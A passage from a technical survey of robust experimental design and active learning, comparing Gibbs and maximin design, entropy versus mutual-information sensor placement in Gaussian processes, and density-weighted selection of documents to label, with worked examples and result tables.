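| Straight line, ordinary | 0.134 | 0.548 | 0.162 |
| Straight line, Gibbs | 0.077 | 0.480 | 0.113 |
| Drug concentration, ordinary | 0.111 | 0.516 | 0.237 |
| Drug concentration, Gibbs | 0.348 | 0.367 | 0.204 |
| Locating two objects, ordinary | 0.0001 | 0.124 | 0.046 |
| Locating two objects, Gibbs | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

The Gibbs method helped with outliers in all three problems. In the drug problem, where half of the readings could be outliers and ω was 0.2, it made the distance three times larger when the model was right. In the straight-line problem with ω = 1, it did not increase the distance when the model was right, but Barlas and colleagues had deliberately used a poor prior, which gives faster learning an advantage. Lowering ω to 0.4 in that problem raised the distance to about 0.91 both with and without outliers.

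Most of the protection comes from the updating rule rather than the choice of queries. In the drug problem with outliers, choosing queries by ordinary EIG but updating with the Gibbs posterior lowered the distance from 0.516 to 0.399. Also choosing the queries by Gibbs EIG lowered it only a little further, to 0.367. In a fourth problem, about a person's preferences between baskets of goods, random queries with Gibbs updating did about as well as Gibbs EIG.

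The Gibbs EIG does not reliably move queries away from the extremes. For the straight line, the queries stayed at or very near the ends. In the drug problem, ordinary EIG peaked between 15 and 20 hours, and using the loss that discounts unexpected readings moved the peak to between 22 and 24 hours, the end of the range.

Barlas and colleagues also tested R-IDeA. With outliers in the straight-line problem, its distance was 0.721, worse than the 0.548 of ordinary EIG, so its protection against a wrong curve does not seem to extend to bad readings. R-IDeA also did worse at locating two objects with a correct model, where its distance was 0.094 and ordinary EIG's was 0.0001. Barlas and colleagues think this is because R-IDeA needs a fixed list of candidate positions.

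### Planning for the worst case

The first two remedies each target particular faults, whereas *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats planning as a game. The experimenter chooses how to measure, and an imaginary opponent called "nature" then chooses the true process that makes the measurements least informative. Nature's choice can differ from the experimenter's model only up to a fixed amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probability distributions. Without that limit, nature could make the readings unrelated to the parameters, and no experiment would reveal anything about them.

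The solution is to maximise Sibson's α-mutual information, where α lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 suits a model we trust and gives a result close to the ordinary EIG. A smaller value allows for a larger difference between the model and reality. The corresponding update raises the probability of each reading to the power α before multiplying it by the prior, which is the same cautious version of Bayesian updating as before.

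For a straight line with normally distributed noise, the new score equals the ordinary EIG with noise variance σ²/α in place of σ². For the spring with one unknown slope, it is

½ log₂(1 + αx²),

which still increases with the load x. With α = 0.1, a reading at x = 10 is worth 1.73 bits instead of 3.33, but the learner still hangs the heaviest load it is allowed. If the model was right after all, the experimenter needs ten times as many readings for the same precision.

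Several measurements planned together also stay at the ends of the range, because the score has no peak inside the range for any one of them. But α can change how they are divided between the ends, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the slope and intercept each have prior variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the noise variance is 1, and the experimenter plans two measurements. The best plan takes one at each end if α is above 2/3, and both at the same end if α is below 2/3. An experimenter with more doubt about the model therefore gets less varied data.

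Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated experiments on a line whose noise had heavier tails than the model assumed. Lowering α from 1 to 0.056 reduced the typical parameter error only from 0.257 to 0.247 for the optimal design, but from 0.682 to 0.462 for random designs. The true relationship in this test was a line, as the model assumed, so measuring at the ends was still a good idea.

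The method helped more in a simulated comparison of two versions of a product, where the success rates varied more than the model allowed. The experimenter divided 100 people between the two versions. At α = 1 the best division was 41 to 59, with an error of 0.106. At α = 0.147 the method assigned all 100 people to one version and the error fell to 0.071, though the experimenter would learn nothing about the other version from such a trial. At α = 0.011 the error rose to 0.120. Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning can be too conservative, and they leave the choice of α to the experimenter's judgement.

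| Remedy | Protects against | Cost when the model is right | Effect on extreme queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-IDeA | A curve of the wrong shape | Little in its authors' tests, large in one test by Barlas and colleagues | One factor favours typical inputs, another can outweigh it |
| Gibbs EIG | Outliers and a wrong noise distribution | Slower learning if ω is low | Almost none for a line; towards the end of the range in one drug test |
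| Maximin design | The worst case within a set distance of the model | Each reading counts for less | Stays at the ends for a line |

Neither of the last two approaches would correct the line fitted to x². The readings at each end agree, so none of them looks like an outlier, and more cautious updating with little prior information still leads to a constant of 1. The maximin guarantee covers modest curvature in principle, but it guarantees information about the line's parameters, which is of limited use when the line is the wrong shape. Box and Draper's old rule does better here because it allows for the possibility that the curve may bend.

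### When a distant reading exposes the wrong model

Doubt about the model is also a good reason to take extreme measurements, because a wrong model often agrees with the truth near the data used to fit it and departs from it further away. Suppose the truth is again x² and the experimenter has measured equally often at −0.5, 0 and +0.5. The fitted line is the constant 1/6, which misses the three averages by at most 0.17, and moderate noise could hide that. At x = 1 the same line is wrong by 0.83.

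To estimate the coefficient of x² as precisely as possible, the experimenter should take half of the measurements in the middle of the range and a quarter at each end. If the range extends from −a to +a, the variance of the estimate is 4σ²/(na⁴), so halving the range means taking 16 times as many measurements for the same precision. This test needs measurements both at the ends and in the middle, but a learner that assumes a straight line never takes any in the middle.

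A surprising reading can show that a straight-line model is wrong only if the learner also considers a curved model or separately checks how well the line fits. Otherwise, a learner with a fixed noise variance will tilt or shift the line, and its error bars will shrink as usual. If the noise variance is unknown, the learner will attribute the mismatch to noise. This is why MacKay's warning that his criteria assume a correct model class matters in practice.

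Protection against outliers makes it harder to discover where the model fails. A loss that discounts unexpected readings will discount corrupted measurements and also the first good measurement from a region where the model is wrong. A single reading can't distinguish the two, but repeating the measurement at the same input usually can, because a random fault is unlikely to produce the same value again. If the true curve departs from the model there, the second reading will be close to the first.

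## Placing temperature and rainfall sensors

With a straight-line model, measurements at the two ends of the range also give a good estimate of the middle. Temperature in a building doesn't follow such a simple pattern, and a reading at one wall gives little information about a desk twenty metres away. A learner that measures where it is most uncertain still tends to place sensors along the walls, which leaves the temperature in the middle largely unknown.

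Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, explained why uncertainty-based selection favours extreme inputs and tested a correction. They modelled indoor temperature and regional rainfall as Gaussian processes. The task was to place sensors at a few locations from a finite set and predict the values at the rest.

### Why the entropy rule chooses the boundary

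The planner's goal seems sensible: after reading the sensors, it should have as little entropy as possible left about the locations without one. By the rules of entropy,

H(unsensed | sensed) = H(all locations) − H(sensed).

The model fixes the joint entropy of all the locations, so minimising the entropy of the unsensed locations given the sensed ones means maximising H(sensed). The best sensors by this measure are those whose readings are hardest to predict from one another. Finding the best set is NP-complete, so planners usually add one sensor at a time, each at the location with the highest variance given the sensors already placed.

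Variance is usually highest far from the existing sensors, and in a bounded area the places farthest from one another are along the border. But a sensor is most informative about its immediate surroundings, and part of a border sensor's surroundings lies outside the area. *Model-based Design for GPs* explains that a sensor on the edge of a square covers half as much of the square as one deep inside, and a sensor in a corner covers a quarter as much.

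A sensor's score in the formula includes the uncertainty it removes about its own location, because that location no longer counts as unsensed. A sensor in a remote corner can therefore score well even if its reading reveals almost nothing about anywhere else. With equal noise everywhere, BALD would choose the same locations.

The problem gets worse with more inputs, because more of the space lies near the boundary. On a regular grid with ten values per input, 36% of the points are on the boundary with two inputs, 59% with four and 74% with six (Beck and Guillas, 2014, *Sequential Design with Mutual Information for Computer Experiments (MICE)*).

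### Information about the other locations

Caselton and Zidek proposed a different score in 1984, the mutual information between the sensed and the unsensed locations:

MI = H(unsensed) − H(unsensed | sensed).

This counts only what the readings reveal about places without a sensor. Krause and colleagues maximise it greedily. Adding a sensor at location y raises the score by half the logarithm of this ratio, so the planner picks the location where the ratio is highest:

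(variance at y given the sensors placed so far) / (variance at y given all the other unsensed locations).

The numerator is the entropy rule's score. The denominator measures how uncertain y would remain if the planner knew the values at every other unsensed location. A location on the edge has neighbours on only one side, so its denominator tends to be larger, which lowers the ratio.

Finding the best set for this score is NP-complete too, but the greedy rule is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible mutual information for the same number of sensors, minus a small term that depends on the grid. The guarantee depends on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which adding a sensor to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. The standard theorem also requires that the score never fall as sensors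 are added. Mutual information does eventually fall, because with sensors everywhere there is nothing left to predict, but Krause and colleagues proved that the fall is negligible if the grid is fine enough for the number of sensors. In a test with 16 locations and up to five sensors, the greedy choice was within 5% of the best.

The 63% guarantee covers only how well the greedy rule maximises its score, not whether the score is a good one. *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (2024) proves the same bound for the information that noisy sensors give about all locations, including their own. When the sensors have equal noise, that score ranks sets of sensors exactly as entropy does, so the entropy rule, which favours the boundary, has the same guarantee.

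The guarantee can also fail when only some locations matter. Suppose one sensor measures the target plus a disturbance, and another measures only the disturbance. The second sensor is useless alone but becomes valuable once the first is in place, so returns increase rather than diminish.

### Averaging the variance over a region

An older remedy keeps the variance but measures it across the whole region. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, choose the query that is expected to leave the lowest average variance over the inputs on which the model will have to predict. (EPIG is the information-theoretic relative of this rule.) In a Gaussian process with exact sensors, a reading at y lowers the variance at x by

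cov(x, y)² / var(y),

where both quantities are conditional on the existing sensors. The planner averages this over many reference points x and picks the y with the largest average.

The rules lead to different placements in a small example. A corridor 40 metres long has five possible sensor positions, 10 metres apart. The temperature at each position has variance 1. The correlation between positions is 0.8 at 10 metres and 0.64 at 20 metres, and it keeps falling by a factor of 0.8 every 10 metres. A sensor with no measurement error is already at 0 metres, and the planner has one more to place.

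| Position of the new sensor | Variance there beforehand | Average variance left in the corridor | Mutual information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 20 m | 0.59 | 0.23 | 2.69 |
| 30 m | 0.74 | 0.19 | 3.36 |
| 40 m | 0.83 | 0.21 | 2.31 |

The entropy rule picks the far end, and the other two rules pick 30 metres. A sensor at the far end removes more variance at its own position than one at 30 metres (0.83 against 0.74), but less in total across the other positions (0.63 against 0.85). The ratio is lower at the far end because its denominator is larger. The single neighbour there would leave a variance of 0.36, while the two neighbours of the 30-metre position would leave 0.22.

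The two corrections choose different positions when the available positions are closer together. If the sensor can go anywhere, the average-variance rule picks a point about 28.5 metres along. With a position at every metre, the mutual information rule picks 39 metres, one step from the end, because only the outermost position lacks a neighbour on one side. Beck and Guillas show more generally that on a dense grid with little noise, mutual information behaves like the maximum-variance rule. This is a problem because the 63% guarantee needs a fine grid, but the correction weakens when the grid is too fine.

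Cohn and colleagues tested the average-variance rule on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The learner had to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. At each step it drew 64 random candidates and 64 reference points, and it queried the candidate with the lowest expected average variance. With a model made of 60 overlapping normal distributions, the learner's squared error was consistently about a third of the error from random queries.

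That test did not include a maximum-variance learner. Seo, Wallat and colleagues compared both rules on a two-dimensional toy problem and a real benchmark in *Gaussian Process Regression* (2000). They judged variance to be a reasonable basis for choosing data, and Krause and colleagues cite the work as some evidence that averaging can improve predictions.

Later comparisons mostly favour averaging, though not always by much:

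- Beck and Guillas simulated a smooth random surface with 121 candidate points. Averaging and mutual information did about equally well, and maximum variance did worse, partly because it put most of its points on the boundary. All three beat random choice.
- *Model-based Design for GPs* starts with 12 points on a surface whose only features are in one quarter of the square, and adds 88 more. Both rules end with about the same error, but averaging gets there sooner. It leaves more uncertainty along the boundary.
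- *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) uses the two rules to decide which abilities of an AI model to test next. Averaging reduced the error faster in one experiment, while in another the errors were similar.

The same difference matters when the learner chooses from a pool instead of a continuous area. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) notes that a pure maximum-variance rule tends to pick isolated outliers, whereas an averaging rule scores each point by how much it lowers uncertainty across all the reference sites.

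### Results for indoor temperature and regional rainfall

Krause and colleagues used temperature data from 46 sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley. They estimated the covariance from three days of readings and used the next two days for testing. Their rainfall data covered 167 regions of Washington and Oregon, about 50 kilometres apart, from 1949 to 1994. In each case the planner picked a subset of the locations, and Krause and colleagues measured how well the readings there predicted those at the remaining locations.

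Mutual information gave lower prediction errors than entropy in almost all the comparisons, which used up to about 30 sensors. For rainfall, the entropy rule often needed several extra sensors to match mutual information, and it put more of its sensors near the border. Krause and colleagues left out error bars because readings close together in time are not independent, so small differences in error between the rules mean little.

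Choosing locations by mutual information avoids wasting sensors at the boundary, but it can still place some there. In a test with 22 temperature sensors, it favoured two sides of the laboratory, where the temperature pattern was most complex. Even so, the predicted variance was lower almost everywhere than with the sensors chosen by the entropy rule.

Krause and colleagues also compared the rules with classical designs for predicting chosen target locations. Besides D-optimal designs, they tried A-optimal designs, which minimise the sum of the variances at the targets, and E-optimal designs, which minimise the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance matrix. With 12 targets in the laboratory, mutual information had the lowest error for every number of sensors above one. E-optimal designs did about as well as entropy, and the other two did worse. On a subset of 111 rainfall regions, D-optimal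 designs were slightly better than mutual information, but on all 167 mutual information was best. (The A-optimal calculation ran out of memory on the full set.)

The poor result for A-optimality probably doesn't count against averaging, even though the two minimise much the same thing. The solver divided an unlimited number of measurements among the locations, and Krause and colleagues then kept the locations with the largest shares. This rounding isn't guaranteed to give a good set of ten sensors, and the greedy average-variance rule doesn't use it.

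### A known region and a trustworthy covariance

Both corrections require the planner to say in advance where predictions matter. If the corridor in the example continued to 80 metres, the position at 40 metres would be in the middle, and there would be no reason to avoid it. The choice of reference points also affects where the sensors go. *Model-based Design for GPs* averages the variance over a 10 × 10 grid, which has 36 of its 100 points on the edge, and the chosen sites move back almost to the boundary.

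The corrections also depend on the covariance function, which determines how much a reading at one place reveals about another. Calculating mutual information requires covariances for every location, while calculating entropy requires them only among the selected locations. Caselton and colleagues argued against using mutual information in 1992 partly for this reason. Krause and colleagues reply that methods for estimating covariances have improved since then. However, their main comparisons used covariances estimated from readings at all the locations, which a planner with only a few sensors would not have.

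They tested how much the covariance estimate matters by comparing a standard model, which assumes that correlation depends only on distance, with a more flexible one that lets it vary from place to place, as it might around walls or mountains. For temperature, the flexible model fitted to 10 sensors predicted about as well as the standard model fitted to 40. For rainfall, the flexible model with 20 sensors predicted better than the standard model with 160. In these tests, assuming the wrong form of covariance hurt predictions more than having too few sensors.

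The average-variance rule also ignores bias, as Cohn and colleagues acknowledge, so it would not correct the errors of a straight line fitted to a curve.

### Learning the covariance from the same few points

If the covariance is known, the readings don't affect the variances, as with the spring, so a planner can choose every location in advance. In practice, the learner often has to estimate the covariance from the readings as it collects them. Each reading can then change where the learner measures next, and an early error in the estimate can persist because it affects which locations the learner chooses.

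*Model-based Design for GPs* describes such a loop. The surface has bumps in one part of the square and is almost flat elsewhere, including at the boundary. If the first 12 points miss the bumps, the fitted model may treat all variation as noise and have a very long length-scale. The variance is then highest at the edges, so the maximum-variance rule selects points there. The values measured there are close to zero, which fits the mistaken model, and the rule may never select a point in the interior. To prevent this, the textbook caps the length-scale while data are scarce. It also suggests starting with more points or using the average-variance rule.

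Widely spaced points make the error more likely, because they give little evidence about short-range variation and bias the estimate towards long length-scales. Suppose the planner has sensors at both ends of the corridor, and their similar readings lead it to estimate the correlation between neighbouring positions as 0.95 instead of 0.8. It will then calculate a variance of 0.10 in the middle, where its expected squared error is 0.42. Neither correction can detect this, because both calculate their scores from the same estimate.

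A length-scale that is too short instead makes nearly every unmeasured point look equally uncertain, so the variance gives little guidance on where to measure next. In an example from *ALABI* (2026), the fitted curves oscillate wildly between the data points, the error bars are much too wide, and the average prediction is wrong.

Beck and Guillas found that, on a standard test function, re-estimating the length-scales as data arrived gave much better predictions than using simple fixed guesses. They also warn that treating the estimates as the true values tends to understate the prediction error.

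A learner could instead choose points to learn the length-scale, but *Model-based Design for GPs* finds that this clusters the points and leaves large areas empty. The predictions are then excellent or disastrous, depending on whether a cluster lands on the bumps. The textbook suggests learning the length-scale first and then switching to the average-variance rule. Krause and colleagues propose averaging the mutual information over several plausible covariances. The averaged score is still submodular, and the greedy guarantee still holds if the grid is fine enough for every one of those covariances.

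## Choosing documents to label

Planners who place sensors know the area they want to predict, so they can tell when a location is on its edge. A text classifier has no defined area, only a collection of unlabelled documents. The equivalent of a location on the edge is a document that resembles few of the others.

In Baum and Lang's 1992 experiment, annotators labeled constructed images of handwritten characters near a neural network's decision boundary, where the predicted character changes from one to another. An image halfway between a 5 and an 8 usually combines parts of both, so the annotators saw many hybrids. Settles suggests that a learner composing its own text might likewise produce gibberish. A modern language model would write readable text, but a document halfway between two categories could still have no correct label.

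In 1994, Lewis and Gale proposed drawing queries from a pool of real documents. This rules out impossible inputs, but a large pool contains spam, misfiled messages and posts in the wrong language.

### A lone document on the boundary

Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a post, and converts the total into a probability. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and words the classifier has never seen have a weight of zero.

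Post A is an advertisement in Finnish that someone sent to the wrong group. None of its words occur in any other post, so its total is zero and its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Post B is about a coach and a trade, and about 200 other posts share some of its words. The classifier gives it a 0.6 probability of being about hockey, so its entropy is 0.97 bit.

Uncertainty sampling picks post A. Labeling it changes only the weights of the Finnish words, so the predictions for all the other posts stay the same. Labeling post B would have improved some of the weights behind 200 predictions.

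BALD, which selects documents by their expected information gain about the model's weights, also favours long posts full of strange words. Take a Bayesian classifier in which the weight of each unseen word has mean 0 and variance 1, and a normal curve converts the sum of a post's word weights into a probability. The label of a post with one unseen word gives 0.28 bit of information about the weights. With nine unseen words the gain is about 0.67 bit, and with a hundred it is about 0.90 bit. These labels reveal something about the weights of the strange words, but those weights affect no other post.

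### When a linear classifier picks extreme inputs

A fitted straight line has its widest error bars at the ends of the range. In a linear classifier with a single set of weights, however, the entropy of the prediction is highest at the decision boundary, where the weighted sum is zero, and falls on either side. With only one input feature, this boundary is a single point, and uncertainty sampling moves towards it and away from the ends. If 1,000 documents lie along a line and an unknown threshold perfectly separates the two classes, a binary search finds the threshold with about ten labels.

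With two or more inputs, the boundary is a line or surface that runs through the data and beyond it. The entropy is 1 bit everywhere on the boundary, so uncertainty sampling treats a typical document there the same as a bizarre one. It picks whichever document happens to be closest to the boundary. Mussmann and Liang, in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018), analysed a learner that picks from a very large random sample of data points. Its queries fall along the boundary in proportion to how common data points are there, so it rarely picks outliers. A pool of a thousand documents with ten thousand different words is much sparser, and the document closest to the boundary may have no near neighbours.

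Scores that include uncertainty about the weights favour points at the far ends of the boundary. Tilting the boundary slightly moves it most at the ends, so the plausible classifiers disagree most there. The same leverage effect favours measurements at the ends of the input range when fitting a straight line.

Another rule, expected gradient length, picks the document whose label is expected to change the model's weights most. For logistic regression, the score is 2p(1 − p) times the Euclidean length of the document's word-count vector, where p is the predicted probability. Documents with unusually large counts therefore tend to score highly, and Settles warns that a single badly scaled feature can distort the score.

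### Estimating the error on the other documents

The most direct remedy is to score a document by how much its label would improve the predictions for the rest of the pool. Roy and McCallum, in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (2001), did this for text. For each candidate document, their learner

1. adds the document to the training data with one of its possible labels;
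2. retrains the classifier and adds up the entropy of its predictions for the other unlabelled documents;
3. repeats this for every possible label and averages the totals, weighting each label by its current probability.

The learner queries the document with the lowest average. Post A would score badly because its label leaves the entropy of the other posts unchanged. If the label of post B lowers the entropy of 200 posts by 0.02 bit each, it removes 4 bits. (EPIG, which comes up with very large pools, also scores a query by its effect on other predictions.)

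With 1,000 documents and two labels, the learner has to retrain the classifier 2,000 times and make about two million predictions before each query. Roy and McCallum reduced this computation with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the words in a document as independent and can learn from a new document by updating a few counts. They recalculated only the parts of each prediction that the new document affected, and they considered 250 random candidates per query. Choosing a query then typically took less than a second, while a person needs 30 seconds or more to label a document. But for models that label every word in a sentence, Settles notes that the computation grows exponentially with the length of the sentence.

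Roy and McCallum compared the method with density-weighted query-by-committee, an earlier method that McCallum had helped develop. The table shows how many queries each method needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy | Error estimation | Density-weighted committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer graphics or X Windows newsgroup | 77% | 16 | 68 |
| PC hardware or Microsoft Windows newsgroup | 75% | 42 | 70 |
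| One type of engineering job or five others | 82% | 5 | 36 |

In the first task, an average of 9.8 of the first ten documents the new method chose were tutorials, how-to guides or FAQs. These documents cover much of a newsgroup's vocabulary, so labeling one affects many predictions.

The method can miss the classifier's confident mistakes, a weakness that the results do not show. The learner uses its current classifier to estimate both the probability of each label and the remaining error, so it favours documents that would reinforce its existing predictions. Roy and McCallum argue that this is reasonable because the most useful labels usually agree with most existing predictions. But if the classifier assigns high probability to the wrong label for a group of documents, the entropy there is already low, so the learner is unlikely to query them. Roy and McCallum also tried estimating the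 number of wrong predictions instead of the entropy, but this did no better than random choice, and they could not explain why.

### Multiplying uncertainty by density

Density weighting is a remedy that requires less computation. The learner multiplies its uncertainty about each document by a measure of how similar the document is to the rest of the pool, so it chooses an outlier only if it is far more uncertain about that document than about typical ones.

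*Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification* (McCallum and Nigam, 1998) combined this with query-by-committee, in which several classifiers are trained on the same labels and the learner requests labels for the documents they classify differently. The combined method needed less than two thirds as many labels as earlier committee methods.

*Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification* (Nigam, 2001) describes the method. The learner draws three classifiers from the posterior and measures how far each one's predicted probabilities are from the average of the three. This is the second form of BALD, estimated from three models. A document's density depends on how closely its word frequencies match those of every other document. The learner asks for the label of the document with the highest product of disagreement and density.

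Nigam tested this on posts from five newsgroups, starting with one labelled post from each:

| Way of choosing documents | Labels needed for 51% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Disagreement × density, from a pool | 30 |
| Disagreement alone, from a pool | 40 |
| Disagreement alone, from a stream | 51 |
| Random | 59 |

The first few choices were usually FAQs, as with Roy and McCallum's method. The density factor also favoured longer documents, whose word frequencies are closer to those of the whole collection.

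Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, gave density weighting a general form, which they call information density:

score(x) = uncertainty(x) × (average similarity of x to the pool)^β.

The exponent β sets the weight given to typicality. Settles and Craven measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two documents' lists of feature counts. When the features are words, the similarity is 0 for documents that share no words and 1 for documents that use the same words in the same proportions.

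Consider three unlabelled posts. The first is odd, with an entropy of 1 bit and an average similarity of 0.05. The second is ordinary, and the classifier gives its likelier label a probability of about 0.76. The third is an FAQ that resembles much of the pool, and the classifier gives its likelier label a probability of about 0.95.

| | Odd post | Ordinary post | FAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
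| Average similarity | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Score with β = 0 | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Score with β = 0.5 | 0.22 | **0.44** | 0.23 |
| Score with β = 1 | 0.05 | **0.24** | 0.18 |
| Score with β = 2 | 0.003 | 0.07 | **0.11** |

With β = 0, the rule is ordinary uncertainty sampling and picks the odd post. For any β between about 0.12 and 1.42, it picks the ordinary post. Above that range, it picks an FAQ whose label the learner can already predict fairly well. Only the ratios between similarities matter, since doubling all of them would leave the ranking unchanged.

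### Results by collection

Settles and Craven tested the formula on marking names, titles and other items in text. They set β to 1 without tuning it. Each run started with five labelled examples and added 150 more. They measured performance by the area under the curve of F1 scores, which has a maximum of 150. F1 combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of true items found.

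| Collection | Examples | Random | Entropy | Entropy × density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 19,959 | 78.8 | **90.1** | 89.6 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 18,854 | 59.9 | 71.5 | **73.1** |
| Human gene names | 10,000 | 34.6 | 56.0 | **59.1** |
| Fruit fly gene names | 1,220 | 112.1 | 125.4 | **126.8** |
| Headers of research papers | 935 | 76.0 | **80.8** | 80.2 |
| Email signatures and quoted replies | 617 | 129.1 | 131.4 | **131.5** |
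| Bibliographic references | 500 | **90.0** | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| Fields within email signatures | 250 | 84.3 | 87.6 | **88.5** |
| Average | | 83.1 | 91.4 | **92.2** |

Density weighting improved on entropy in six of the eight collections. Settles and Craven write that it never performs poorly and seems particularly effective on large collections, but random choice was better on the references and entropy alone was better on the largest collection. On average, choosing by entropy raised the score by 8.3 points over random choice and density weighting added only another 0.8, so outliers do not seem to have wasted many queries in these collections.

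Querying short sentences did more damage. Earlier researchers had often divided a sentence's entropy by its length to keep the learner from simply picking long sentences. With this change, the learner tended to pick short ones, some of which contained little or nothing to mark. Its average score was 78.0, below random choice, and on the news articles it scored 38.9, against 78.8 for random choice.

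Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Active Learning with Sampling by Uncertainty and Density for Word Sense Disambiguation*, average a document's similarity to its 20 nearest neighbours rather than to the whole pool, then multiply by entropy. This changes how typical a document appears when it mixes two topics. Suppose half of a pool is about baseball and half about hockey, and that two posts have a similarity of 0.4 if they are about the same sport and 0 otherwise. An ordinary post then has an average similarity of 0.20 to the pool. A post that combines one text about each sport has a similarity of 0.28 to every post, so the information density formula treats it as more typical than any ordinary post. Like Baum and Lang's hybrids, the combined post may have no correct label. Averaging over the 20 nearest neighbours reverses the order, giving 0.40 for the ordinary post and 0.28 for the combined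 one.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a better way to choose the first ten documents than picking them at random. They divided the pool into ten clusters and labelled the document nearest the centre of each. The table shows each method's total shortfall in accuracy divided by that of uncertainty sampling with a random start, so lower is better.

| Method | Senses of the word "interest" | Two newsgroups | University web pages |
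|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy × density, random start | 0.811 | 0.588 | 0.748 |
| Entropy alone, clustered start | 0.947 | 0.409 | 0.669 |
| Entropy × density, clustered start | 0.758 | 0.257 | 0.595 |

For the newsgroups and web pages, choosing ten typical documents at the start helped more than weighting every later query by density. Adding density to entropy with fixed weights, instead of multiplying the two, gave erratic results. In *Active Learning With Sampling by Uncertainty and Density for Data Annotations*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2010) later extended the tests to six datasets and again found that density weighting was effective.

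### Why density weighting can stop helping

Much of the benefit of weighting uncertainty by similarity comes early, when many typical documents are also uncertain. Later, the uncertain documents that remain are mostly in sparse regions, and the learner can end up querying typical documents whose labels it can already predict. Suppose a typical document has a similarity of 0.30 and an entropy of 0.2 bit, which means that the classifier gives its likelier label a probability of 97%. With β = 1 its score is 0.06, so the learner chooses it over an odd document with an entropy of 1 bit and a score of 0.05.

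Donmez, Carbonell and Bennett, in *Dual Strategy Active Learning* (2007), found this pattern in experiments on standard datasets, none of which were text. Density weighting reduced the error quickly and then almost stalled, while plain uncertainty sampling kept improving and overtook it. Their method, DUAL, starts with density weighting and watches the classifier's own estimate of its average error on the unlabelled inputs. When that estimate stops falling, DUAL switches to the score

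(1 − ε) × uncertainty + ε × density,

where ε is the estimated error of uncertainty sampling. The learner gets this estimate by running uncertainty sampling on inputs that it has already labelled, so it needs no extra labels. As ε falls, the score moves closer to pure uncertainty.

After the 40th query, DUAL had a lower error than density weighting on all six datasets. Three quarters of the way through the remaining queries, the reduction in error ranged from 6% on diabetes records to 50% on telling the letter M from N. DUAL also beat uncertainty sampling on five of the six. On the letters V and Y, it switched too late because its estimate of the error was inaccurate early on.

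The exception was a dataset of DNA sequences, where choosing by density alone was the worst method for about the first 40 queries and the best after that. Donmez and colleagues improved DUAL's result there by changing how the formula weights the two terms, but they made the change after seeing the problem, and there would have been no way to tell in advance which version to use.

### Whether similarity is a reliable guide

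Comparing every pair of documents takes a lot of computation, since a pool of 20,000 has about 200 million pairs. Settles and Craven reply that the learner needs to do this only once, before the first query, and it took them under two hours for the biomedical abstracts. With cosine similarity, the learner can avoid comparing pairs altogether. It can scale each document's list of counts to length one, average the scaled lists, and multiply each scaled list by that average, entry by entry. For each document, the products add up to exactly its average similarity to the pool, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of documents.

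Accuracy is a harder problem. Roy and McCallum call density a rough heuristic because it does not measure how a document's label would change other predictions. Two documents can share many words that have nothing to do with the categories, or discuss the same subject in different words. Similarities can also become nearly equal in spaces with many dimensions. This is fairly harmless, because the density factor is then almost constant and the learner chooses documents much as uncertainty sampling would.

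These text experiments date from 1998 to 2010, and most used word counts or features designed by hand, so their results may not carry over to language models' representations. These can place two documents close together even if they share no words, which could make density more meaningful. But the right β might be very different. If all average similarities were between 0.8 and 0.9, the density factor with β = 1 could change the ratio between two scores by at most 12.5%. β would have to be about 15 to favour the most typical document over the least typical by six to one, as in the example of the odd and ordinary posts.

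### Rare documents that matter

A density factor lowers the scores of rare documents that matter as well as those of useless outliers. Suppose a company has 10,000 customer messages, of which 100 report a dangerous fault. If two messages of the same type have a similarity of 0.4 and messages of different types have none, the average similarity is 0.004 for the fault reports and 0.396 for the rest. With β = 1, a fault report with the maximum entropy scores lower than any ordinary message with an entropy above 0.01 bit. The learner would not select any fault reports until the classifier assigned a probability of about 99.9% to one label for every ordinary message.

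Averaging over the 20 nearest neighbours removes this penalty because each fault report has 99 others like it. Averaging would not help with a fault that only three customers had reported. It also raises the scores of useless documents that resemble one another, and the same problem occurs with collective outliers among questions about images.

People can also look for rare cases themselves. Langford's lecture slides, *Active Learning*, cite a 2010 study by Attenberg and Provost in which adding rare examples that people had found improved the classifier. Langford adds that searching for documents the current classifier gets wrong does not help in general, and that it is more useful to find a document showing that every classifier of the current type must be wrong somewhere. The learner can then start with simple classifiers and move to more complex ones when a search proves the simple ones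 inadequate. In some cases, this greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

### Clusters that the learner never checks

Staying close to the boundary can also be a mistake. Langford gives an example with four groups of inputs along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. The learner has to place a single threshold, predicting "no" to its left and "yes" to its right. The following labels produce his figures:

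| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | no |
| 2 | 5% | yes |
| 3 | 5% | "no" in the left half, "yes" in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | yes |

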